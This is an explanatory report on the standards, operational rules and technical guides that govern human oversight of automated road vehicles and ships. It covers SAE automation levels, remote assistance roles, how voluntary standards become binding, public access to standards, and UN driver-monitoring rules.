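# Standards, operational rules and technical guides for human oversight of automated vehicles and ships

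## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated vehicle or ship?

Human oversight of an automated vehicle or ship means monitoring it, advising it, overriding it, taking over from it or being responsible for it. Automation tends to shift this work to other tasks or people rather than eliminate it. A driver who switches on a system that steers and brakes has less to operate and more to monitor. A company that runs driverless cars employs office staff to help cars that get stuck. A ship that sails with nobody on the bridge still has a master, the person in command. Statutes contain little detail on how these people should do their jobs, and most of it is in technical standards, operational rules and guides.

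### Who is driving, and who responds when something fails

The vocabulary for roads comes mostly from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is ISO's edition of the same text, and ISO lists it as the published edition. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a committee draft of a successor, begun in August 2023.

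The central term is the *dynamic driving task*, the real-time work of driving. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding where or when to go. A system may be able to do the whole task only in certain conditions, so each system also has an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its maker designed it. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight and only on prescribed roads.

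When a sensor breaks or the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, a person or the system must take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a stable stop, which SAE calls a *minimal risk condition*. This response is the *fallback*. The six levels of driving automation specify whether a person or the system is responsible for the driving and for the fallback.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and reacts | Who responds to a failure | Where it works |
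|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No system to limit |
| 1 | Driver and system, one taking the steering and the other the speed | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited domain |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

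From Level 3 upwards, the equipment is an *automated driving system* (ADS), because it performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is running. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) has since applied the levels to heavy vehicles.

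For oversight, the line between Levels 3 and 4 matters most. Some Level 3 systems can pull over on their own when the shoulder is free, but they remain Level 3 as long as they need a person in other cases, whether in the car or in an office. SAE International classes a feature as Level 3 if it relies on a remote person for the fallback, even occasionally. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as its current example of Level 4. Classing a robotaxi as Level 4 is therefore a claim about its remote staff as well as its software. The staff may help the car finish its trip, but the car must be able to reach a safe stop without them.

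Under SAE J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level of automation according to what the feature is meant to do. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could identify the level. The human roles are also defined by what the person is meant to do, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person who stands ready to take over. J3016 describes how the work is divided and imposes no requirements, so a level by itself is poor evidence that anyone is performing the role assigned to them.

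People also misread the SAE level numbers. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) object that readers treat the levels as a ladder on which higher is better, although SAE intends no ranking, and that a single number combines what the system can do with what the person must do. Their own evidence is slight (a workshop with seven experts in Europe and a look at manuals and media), but they also cite a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no Level 3 car had reached the European market. Even specialists can misapply the levels, as Kim and colleagues do when they put lane keeping assistance at Level 1. SAE leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only momentarily.

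### The human roles at a road closure

Suppose a crew has closed a street overnight to repair a water main, but an automated car's map still shows the street as open. Cones block the lane, and the only way past is a temporary path on the other side of the road. What happens next depends on who oversees the car and where they are.

In a Level 2 car, the *supervising driver* watches the road and the system, and corrects the system when it errs. The driver cannot rely on a warning, so if the system heads for traffic cones, the driver has to notice, brake and steer round them.

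A Level 3 car has a *fallback user* ("fallback-ready user" in SAE's wording), who need not watch the road but must be able to drive and must notice when the system requests intervention. SAE International distinguishes this receptivity from monitoring by noting that a person can become aware of a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. At the closure, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user takes the wheel. If the user does nothing, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on.

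A *test safety operator* sits in a vehicle whose automated system is still under trial. Like a Level 2 driver, the operator watches throughout and takes over as soon as the car's behaviour looks wrong. But a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even during testing, so its level doesn't indicate how much work the operator is doing.

If no one is in the driver's seat when the car stops itself at the cones, any help has to come from a distance. *Remote support* is the umbrella term for that help, and SAE added definitions for it in 2021 (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). ISO 7856 sets requirements for this kind of work.

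A *remote monitor* watches one or more vehicles from a distance but takes no part in the driving. For example, when the monitor sees that a car has stopped, they check whether it has passengers and alert a colleague or the police. J3016 does not include this role, although many operations could hardly run without it.

A *remote assistant* gives the car information or advice while the automated system continues to drive. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and signals that it cannot proceed. The assistant supplies a new path, which the vehicle then drives by itself. In another example, the car stops before an object in its lane, and the assistant recognises an empty bag through the cameras and instructs the car to go on. The assistant does not steer in either case, but one who mistakes a solid object for a bag can still contribute to a collision, so "advice"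 understates some of what remote assistants do.

A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and may overrule the automated system. At the closure, this person drives the car round the cones over a wireless link, and so depends on the link in a way that the assistant does not. SAE does not class remote driving as driving automation, because a human is driving. Even someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks is a remote driver, because releasing the button stops the car.

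One employee may hold several of these roles in turn, and can sometimes switch between them with a single click. Some of the work involves no driving. According to SAE International, a fleet operator's functions include acting as the responsible agent for the vehicle when dealing with police and emergency services. This may be the most urgent task when a street is closed.

At sea, the corresponding event might be a channel that the harbour authority has closed after a grounding. A *remote operator* in a remote operations centre ashore monitors or controls some or all of the ship's functions, and could change the route or take over the steering. The *master* commands the ship and is responsible for its safety, whoever is handling the controls, and so decides whether to wait, anchor or divert. A safe fallback is harder to define for a ship than for a road vehicle, which can stop at the roadside,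 because a ship that stops its engines keeps moving with wind and current. The International Maritime Organization's code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code) covers how the master's duties apply to these ships.

Someone has to judge beforehand whether such arrangements will work, usually by means of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the driverless car, the claims might include that the car recognises a closure and stops short of it, that an assistant answers soon enough, and that the car stays safe if the connection drops. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests, call records or staffing figures. A safety case that covers only the software would leave out the people the operation relies on. J3016 does not deal with safety cases, because it classifies features without assessing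 their safety.

### Direct and indirect control

A safety case is a means of human control. According to the University of York's material on human control of AI, when nobody can intervene during operation, people exercise control by deciding whether to let the system operate.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares how US authorities dealt with human control of weapons and of road vehicles between 2012 and 2018, and distinguishes direct from indirect control. *Direct control* is a person's ability to act on the system while it runs. The person may be "in the loop", with constant physical control, as in ordinary driving, or "on the loop", where the system acts and the person can override it. Either form can be exercised from a distance. *Indirect control* is exercised through design. People test a system until they have grounds to trust it,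 and they may also fix in advance the ethical principles it should follow when a crash is unavoidable.

The remote driver and the test safety operator exercise direct control, and the engineers who test the car before release exercise indirect control. The remote assistant fits less well into either category. Firlej and Taeihagh treat the remote operators that California required as people on the loop, because they could take over the car. An assistant who can only propose a path cannot take over, and must rely on the car's design to carry out the advice safely. Much of today's remote work therefore mixes the two kinds of control, and Firlej and Taeihagh argue that direct control has to work together with the car's design features.

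Their military examples show why having an override doesn't establish that a person is in control. They imagine a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do it, and ask whether a human controls the weapon. They also quote a US delegation's point that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a system's recommendations exercises little judgement. A fallback user who has a few seconds to understand a building site is in a similar position, as is an assistant who approves the fortieth suggested path of a shift.

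Detailed rules are therefore more useful to examine than the meaning of "autonomy". Philosophers do not agree on what autonomy means for humans, and a machine can be autonomous in one function and dependent in another. Firlej and Taeihagh mention a sentry gun that finds its targets by itself but cannot move or fire without help. A rule that relies on the word leaves unclear what anyone has to do. In their survey of US state laws, Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C., required a driver who was prepared to take control, but none specified which tasks the driver must perform or under what conditions. Asking about direct control identifies specific gaps in the rules, namely the operator's qualifications, how the override works and how good the communication link must be. Indirect control requires methods of measuring, testing and certifying the system, especially when it fails. Firlej and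 Taeihagh found that the standards bodies active in AI had given less attention to direct control.

SAE reached a similar view from the engineering side. J3016 avoids "autonomous", partly because the word hides whether a vehicle depends on communication with someone outside it. It also avoids "control", which has different meanings in law and engineering, whereas Firlej and Taeihagh keep the term and divide control into types. Their typology is based on public US documents that end in 2018, and they did not study whether any of the rules worked. The wider field has not settled on one way to put human control into practice. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still found many approaches that seemed to diverge.

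Three kinds of document hold most of the detail that "autonomy" leaves out. A *standard* sets definitions, requirements or test methods agreed in a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Examples are J3016 for roads and the vocabulary of autonomous ship systems that ISO published in 2022. An *operational rule* governs how a vehicle or ship runs in service, including staffing, qualifications, permits and reporting. Examples are the California regulations that Firlej and Taeihagh describe, which required companies to monitor their driverless cars continuously over a two-way link, and the watchkeeping requirements in the international convention on seafarers' training. A *technical guide* gives non-binding advice on how to meet a goal or interpret a rule. The US Department of Transportation issued *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, a guide for roads, in 2018. DNV,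 a classification society (a private body that sets technical rules for ships and surveys them), publishes a guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships.

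## Who writes the standards and guides, and how do they become binding?

No single body controls the standards, rules and guides for human oversight. For road vehicles, engineers write voluntary standards through ISO and SAE, governments negotiate vehicle regulations at the United Nations, and national agencies decide who may operate an automated vehicle service. Shipping is more hierarchical. States agree on conventions and codes at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and each ship's flag state (the country that registers it) applies them, usually relying on a classification society to carry out the surveys.

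| Body | Members | Kind of document | Legal force | Current work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TC 204/WG 14, driving automation | Experts from national standards bodies | Performance requirements and tests | Voluntary | ISO/PAS 26361 on remote support functions |
| ISO/TC 22/SC 39, ergonomics of road vehicles | Experts from national standards bodies | Standards and specifications on how people and vehicles interact | Voluntary | ISO/TS 17691 on principles for remote support |
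| SAE On-Road Automated Driving committee | Volunteer engineers | Definitions and recommended practices | Voluntary | Successor to the levels document, with ISO |
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) | Vehicle makers and ADS developers | Best practices | Voluntary | Best practices for operating driverless fleets |
| UL Standards & Engagement | Committee drawn from industry, government, universities and others | UL 4600, a standard for safety cases | Voluntary | Upkeep of UL 4600 |
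| BSI, the British standards body | Panels drawn from industry, government and universities | Specifications and guides | Voluntary | Guides on trials, safety operators and remote operation |
| UNECE's WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, with GRVA, its group on automated vehicles | Governments and the EU; industry groups attend without a vote | UN Regulations and global technical regulations | UN Regulations bind the parties that apply them; global ones need national adoption | Amendments to UN Regulation No. 185 and its global twin, GTR No. 26 |
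| UNECE's WP.1, the UN road traffic forum | Governments | Traffic conventions and resolutions | Conventions bind their parties; resolutions are advice | Proposed legal instrument on automated vehicles in traffic |
| National road agencies | Officials | Regulations, permits and guides | Regulations and permits bind; guides advise | National schemes for driverless services |
| IMO | Member states; industry groups observe | Conventions, codes and guidelines | Conventions bind their parties; a code binds if a convention makes it mandatory | The MASS Code and a planned mandatory version |
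| Classification societies | Private bodies advised by owners, builders and insurers | Class rules and guidelines | Contract, and law where a flag state relies on them | Rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships |
| ISO/TC 8, ships and marine technology | Experts from national standards bodies | Vocabulary and technical standards | Voluntary | Standards for smart and autonomous ships |
| Flag states | National maritime administrations | Laws, certificates and exemptions | Binding on their own ships | Approval of individual ships and trials |

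### How a committee agrees on a text

Suppose a national standards body wants ISO to adopt an invented requirement that "a remote assistant must answer within ten seconds". Two thirds of the countries voting in the technical committee must first approve a project, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must offer experts. A working group of those experts then writes the draft. Any national body interested in the subject may sit on the committee, according to the foreword to SAE International and ISO's joint document on levels of driving automation, and international organisations that have a liaison with ISO also take part. Most participants are engineers, and their employers, often carmakers, suppliers or technology firms, pay for their time.

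Experts draft the standard as individuals, but they don't vote on it as individuals. Each country's standards body consults a committee at home and casts one vote. The working group circulates a committee draft for comment and then a draft international standard, on which the national bodies have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If the drafters then make technical changes, a final eight-week vote follows. Anyone who objects to the ten seconds therefore has several chances to change the number or to turn a requirement into a recommendation, which can matter more than a few seconds either way. ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

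Standards take years to develop. Work on ISO 7856, the standard on remote support for low-speed driverless vehicles, began on 15 April 2022, according to DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). Voting on the draft closed on 11 September 2024, according to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, and ISO published the standard in June 2025. That took three years and two months, which is fairly quick compared with the European average of about six years. The European Commission wants to cut that average to four years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

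The companion document on the people who do the work, ISO/TS 17691, is taking longer. ISO's ergonomics subcommittee registered it on 31 October 2022, and it was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles*. It is to describe the capabilities and limitations of remote monitors and remote assistants. ISO therefore had tests for remote support systems before its ergonomists had agreed on what to expect of the people using them, which seems the wrong way round. The same subcommittee published a specification on the readiness of Level 2 drivers in October 2025, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*. A third project, ISO/PAS 26361, began on 20 January 2026, according to DIN, and will classify remote support functions and set performance requirements for them. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a lighter kind of ISO document that needs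 only a simple majority and has a limited life, so it is a plausible choice for a field in which practice changes faster than committees can approve standards.

SAE has no national delegations. Its experts, more than 9,000 volunteers across all its committees, act as individuals at every stage, and SAE International concludes from this that its standards represent "optimal technical content". That conclusion is generous, because engineers who don't formally represent their employers still work for them and know what their products can do. For some BSI specifications, a sponsor pays for the drafting. A unit of the British government sponsored much of BSI's series on automated vehicles. Company involvement is most direct in AVSC, an industry programme under SAE that companies join to write best practices for companies.

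Governments vote on vehicle regulations at WP.29's meetings in March, June and November, after groups such as GRVA have worked through the technical text. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) sets out the procedure. A UN Regulation, made under a 1958 agreement, needs a qualified majority of the parties present and voting, while a global technical regulation, made under a parallel agreement, needs consensus. UNECE then notifies the parties, and a new or amended UN Regulation enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months. The EU votes according to a position its Council sets before each meeting. For the November 2025 session, that position covered amendments to 31 regulations. With so many items to vote on, most of the debate has to happen earlier, in the technical groups.

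Even so, these regulations change slowly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase of work on UN Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems. It expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

States at the IMO usually decide by consensus. A code begins as a recommendation and becomes mandatory when states amend a convention to require it. The main convention is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), and amendments to its technical chapters take effect on a set date unless enough states object. SOLAS also obliges ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag state recognises, so a treaty already backs the society's private rules in those fields. That obligation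 does not cover how quickly a person ashore answers a call from a ship.

### Seven routes from a voluntary text to a duty

SAE's rules provide for a notice in its documents that their use is "entirely voluntary" and that users are responsible for judging whether they suit a purpose. The ten-second requirement therefore binds nobody when it is published. It becomes binding only if someone else attaches consequences to it, and whoever does so largely determines who can enforce it.

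**Citation in a law.** A legislature or agency can name the standard in a statute or regulation, often without copying its content. The responsible agency can then fine an operator whose assistants take fifteen seconds, or prosecute if the law provides for that. The citation may be indirect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) describes ten standards by ASTM, a private American standards body, that became law in Philadelphia because the city adopted a model building code that refers to them. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, but the code still refers to the old versions. If ISO tightened its limit from ten seconds to eight, an operator under a law that cites the old edition would still have to meet only the ten-second limit. A law can avoid this lag by citing "the latest edition", but then a committee of engineers can change the law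 without the legislature's approval.

United Nations regulations incorporate private standards in a similar way. One amendment on the November 2025 list updated the symbols for vehicle controls to match a new edition of an ISO standard. A draft regulation on marker lamps, which show other road users that an automated driving system is driving, takes the colour of the light from SAE J3134, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If governments adopt the draft, lamp makers that seek approval under it will have to use the colour from that voluntary document. Each country will still decide whether vehicles on its roads must, may or must not show the light.

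A law that cites a standard adopts its method of measurement as well as its number. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the ISO method takes too little account of the way smokers cover part of the filter, and a court in Rotterdam agreed. But in April 2026 the EU's highest court held that the foundation could not insist on another method, because it had had access to the ISO standards (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises the judgment). The test method would matter for answering times too. If the cited standard tests the ten-second answering time with one vehicle and one idle assistant, an operator could comply with the law even though its passengers wait two minutes when half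 the fleet calls at once during a storm.

EU product laws often state a broad goal and leave the detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the **presumption of conformity**. For example, if a law required "timely" remote assistance and a harmonised standard set a limit of ten seconds, authorities would presume that an operator answering in nine seconds complied. An operator answering in twelve could still argue that this was timely, but would have to produce the evidence itself. National market surveillance authorities would enforce the law. This remains mostly hypothetical for road vehicles, because EU vehicle law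 relies on type approval and the UN Regulations.

Before selling a new model, a manufacturer must get type approval from a national authority. A technical service tests the model against each applicable regulation, and the authority issues a certificate for the type. The manufacturer must then build every vehicle to match the approved one, and the authority can check production, order corrections or withdraw the approval. Manufacturers like the system because other countries that apply the same UN Regulation recognise the certificate. Under EU law, a UN Regulation can serve either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules. The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal agency can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

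Type approval is poorly suited to the ten-second requirement because it covers the vehicle, not the person in an office who answers its call for help. A regulation could require the vehicle to time its call and stop safely if nobody answers within ten seconds. The approval authority could test that on a track and enforce it. But this requirement would apply only to the vehicle, and the certificate would not show how many assistants are on shift at any given time.

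**Permit conditions.** Permit conditions can bind the office more easily. The agency that licenses a driverless service can make the ten-second limit a condition, ask for the call records every month, and limit the fleet or suspend the permit when the records are bad. The agency does not have to wait for a legislature or a vote in Geneva, and it can set a stricter limit for an operator with a poor history. A flag state can attach the same kind of condition to the certificate or exemption of a remotely operated ship. The drawback is that a company that works in five cities may face five different limits.

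**Official guidance.** An agency may advise operators to follow the standard without requiring it. Nobody can fine an operator for ignoring advice, but the officials who read permit applications usually know their own guide well, and an applicant whose assistants need twenty seconds can expect questions. Guidance also spreads vocabulary. The US Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles 3.0* used the levels from SAE's J3016, and people who have never read that standard now use them too.

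**Contracts and insurance.** A city that hires a company to run driverless shuttles can write the ten-second requirement into the contract and withhold payment when the company misses it. The company can put the same term in its contract with the firm that staffs its remote desk. An insurer can make the requirement a condition of cover, and refuse a claim or raise the premium after a breach. This approach is long established and powerful at sea, where insurers commonly expect a ship to stay in class. A shipowner who breaks a classification society's rules therefore risks losing the insurance as well as the certificate. In general, though, only the parties can enforce a contract, so a cyclist hit by the shuttle usually can't sue under the city's service agreement.

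**Evidence of reasonable care.** The cyclist can sue for negligence, and a standard may count as evidence even if no law, permit or contract mentions it. The cyclist's lawyer can show that the standard called for an answer within ten seconds and that the assistant took forty, then ask the court to infer that a careful operator would have answered sooner. The operator may reply that the standard is voluntary or was written for slower vehicles. Compliance helps a defendant but doesn't settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a court could find that even an answer within ten seconds was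 too slow. This form of enforcement applies only after someone has suffered a loss and is willing to sue.

### Who can read the standard?

ISO sells ISO 7856 for 204 Swiss francs. That is a negligible expense for a robotaxi company, but it might matter to a passengers' group or a town councillor, and readers often need more than one document. For example, ISO/TC 204's *Driving automation and safety systems* describes a standard for motorway driving systems that relies on two other documents for some of its requirements, one on adaptive cruise control and one on the levels of automation. SAE gives J3016 away, while ISO charges for its edition of the same text.

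The objection to this is strongest where a standard has legal effect, because people then have to pay to find out what the law requires of them or of others. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, some of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the refusal in case C-588/21 P because of an overriding public interest in disclosure. The reasoning starts from the standards' legal effect. *Is it really all about the money?*, a case note on the ruling by Kanevskaia, describes harmonised standards as part of EU law, and on that view people should not have to pay a private body to read them.

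The two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, took the ruling calmly. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), they welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed denying harmonised standards any copyright. They added that a right to read a document doesn't include a right to copy it. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers, by contrast, predicted "a full reset" of the European system.

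So far the standards bodies' prediction looks better. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports that only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for in early 2026 were harmonised. DIN lets people read 446 of them online for free, but not download or print them, and its publishing arm reports no financial loss yet. Other countries have changed more. Slovenia now funds free access partly from taxes, and the British, French and Spanish bodies earn most of their money from certification and training. A standards body can evidently survive without selling every copy, but certification income creates its own conflict of interest, and DIN stays out of that business to remain neutral.

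The cigarette case extended the principle to international standards. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that where an EU act relies on ISO standards to impose obligations and protect interests such as health, access must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed this judgment too, and observed that the Court had once again not ruled on whether copyright exists. That reading is more careful than their 2024 statement, because leaving the question open does not confirm that copyright exists. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the Commission in December 2024 over the release of their texts, arguing among other things that it had failed to assess the public interest in international standards separately from harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*,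 2025). The cigarette judgment makes that distinction harder to rely on, at least where EU legislation refers to the ISO text.

American courts have reached a similar result through copyright law. ASTM sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that laws had incorporated, and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of such standards is fair use, as the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* recounts. ASTM then sued UpCodes, a for-profit company that posts building codes and the standards they cite. In April 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia refused to stop UpCodes while the case continues. The judges reasoned that although UpCodes copied the standards whole, its purpose was to tell people what the law is, whereas ASTM publishes them to tell an industry what good practice is. They also found it reasonable to copy the non-mandatory passages,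 because these can help readers understand the mandatory ones.

ASTM's best argument is that it funds its work by selling and licensing standards, so if free copies ruin that trade, the public may end up with fewer or older standards. The judges took this seriously but had no figures on how much of ASTM's revenue comes from standards that laws cite, so they left the question of market harm open, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Rights holders also dispute the rest of the reasoning. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused UpCodes' declared mission with the actual purpose of the copying. KAN overstates the decision when it writes that standards largely forfeit copyright once they enter state law, because the court made only a preliminary finding about one defence.

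These victories are of limited help with documents on remote support, because they depend on how a standard becomes binding. If an EU act imposed the ten seconds by citing an ISO standard, a passenger would have a strong claim to read the standard for free. If an American state cited it in law, somebody could probably post it online. Neither line of cases clearly covers a standard that appears only in a contract, an insurance policy or an expert's testimony, which may well be where a voluntary standard on remote support is used most.

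### Who shapes the standard?

The best-known figures behind the complaint about industry influence come from a neighbouring field. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee that writes European standards for artificial intelligence. Of its 143 members, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). This figure doesn't show who prevailed in any dispute, and applying it to the ISO groups on vehicles would be a guess. The mechanism is the same, though, since taking part requires working time and large firms have more of it to spare.

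The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) addresses the lack of public minutes and participant lists by stating that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a mandatory code of conduct, and that members are reminded of the code at the start of each meeting. Such reminders do little for people outside the meetings. CEN and CENELEC point to the range of contributors, from business and government to consumers and universities. The observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who noted in a letter that the 2024 ruling covers finished standards and leaves open whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman). In November 2026 she asked the Commission to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

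Small firms have a similar complaint. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, with clearer deadlines, a larger role for other standards organisations, and "common specifications" as a fallback when a standard is late. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written on behalf of small businesses and builders, supports the aims but calls for stronger representation. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. The two goals do conflict. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) lists slow delivery and narrow participation as the system's two main faults, and says the court rulings that raised the legal status of harmonised standards have made the delays worse.

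There is also a good reason to include industry, which has the knowledge needed to write the rules. UNECE handles industry's involvement more openly than most bodies. In the debate on marker lamps, Japan, France and OICA, the carmakers' international association, argued for including trailers, while the Commission and the Netherlands had doubts about the turquoise colour. These positions are on the public record, and OICA has no vote.

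A private committee choosing between a ten-second and a thirty-second limit on how long assistants may take to answer would depend even more on companies, because the operators of driverless fleets hold the records of how fast their assistants answer and what happens when they don't. A firm whose staff answer in eight seconds and one whose staff need twenty-five have reasons to favour different limits, and either may be right about safety. But if the committee's minutes are closed, an outsider who buys the finished standard can't tell whether the limit came from a study of incidents or from the slowest member's response times.

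## What do the rules require of a person sitting in the vehicle?

Traffic law requires the driver to pay attention. Technical rules about the driver mostly apply to the car, and require the manufacturer to build one that detects when the driver stops paying attention. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the main rule for Level 2 systems, states in its introduction that it sets no requirements for drivers and cannot guarantee that they will read or understand the manufacturer's instructions. In practice, what a driver must do therefore depends on what the sensors can detect and how long the car waits before it reacts. Safety operators in test vehicles are different, because an employer can select, train and watch them.

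### The driver who supervises

Regulation No. 171 calls Level 2 equipment a "driver control assistance system". The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. The driver can override it at any time by braking or turning the wheel. The steering force needed to override it must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms.

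UNECE defines *driver disengagement* broadly, as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. The system has to infer this mainly from whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver's gaze, or failing that head position, is directed at something relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant but must not include the dashboard or the instrument panel. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, so the manufacturer needs a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up and down again.

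Above 10 km/h, the warnings must come no later than the following times, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go.

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Order to take direct control | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
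| Car begins to stop by itself | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

The car may skip stages or start with a later one. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself safely. On a motorway, a car whose system can propose or start lane changes must be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane before stopping. A driver who lets the car reach the point of stopping itself more than once loses the use of the system until the next start. The car must begin to stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver looks away, and at 120 km/h it covers 600 metres in that time.

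That is still much stricter than the older rule, UN Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, calculates that No. 79 allowed a car to travel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, with nobody holding the wheel, and did not require it to check the driver's eyes. Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), welcomed both changes but wanted the first eye warning after two seconds instead of five. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

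The European Union has a separate rule on distraction that also covers ordinary driving. Since 7 July 2026 every new car and van must have a distraction warning system, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms. New types have needed one since July 2024. According to the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), the car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more, with an extra 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. The driver can turn the warning off until the next start, and the rule requires nothing further if the driver ignores it.

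The two rules fit together badly, because a car may suspend the EU warning while a Level 2 system with its own monitoring is running. On a motorway, a driver who looks down at a phone may therefore get a warning after 3.5 seconds when driving unaided but after 5 seconds when the car is steering, although assisted drivers are more inclined to look away. Regulation No. 171 partly makes up for this, because it covers more directions of gaze and its warnings end with the car stopping. Mütze also complains that the EU system has to detect only long looks towards the lap or feet. That slightly overstates the gap, because the test points in the Commission's annexes include the infotainment screen if it sits more than 30 degrees below eye level.

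In its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* of 13 July 2023, the Commission says it set the requirements at an attainable level because the technology was immature. It also says it plans to adopt requirements by July 2027 that follow technical progress, including on cognitive distraction. Governments at the UN have since adopted a regulation based on the EU rule, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*.

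China is not a party to the 1958 agreement behind the UN Regulations, and has written its own mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026. The industry ministry announced the final standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Li reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have such systems, and more than 30 per cent have a version that follows a navigation route.

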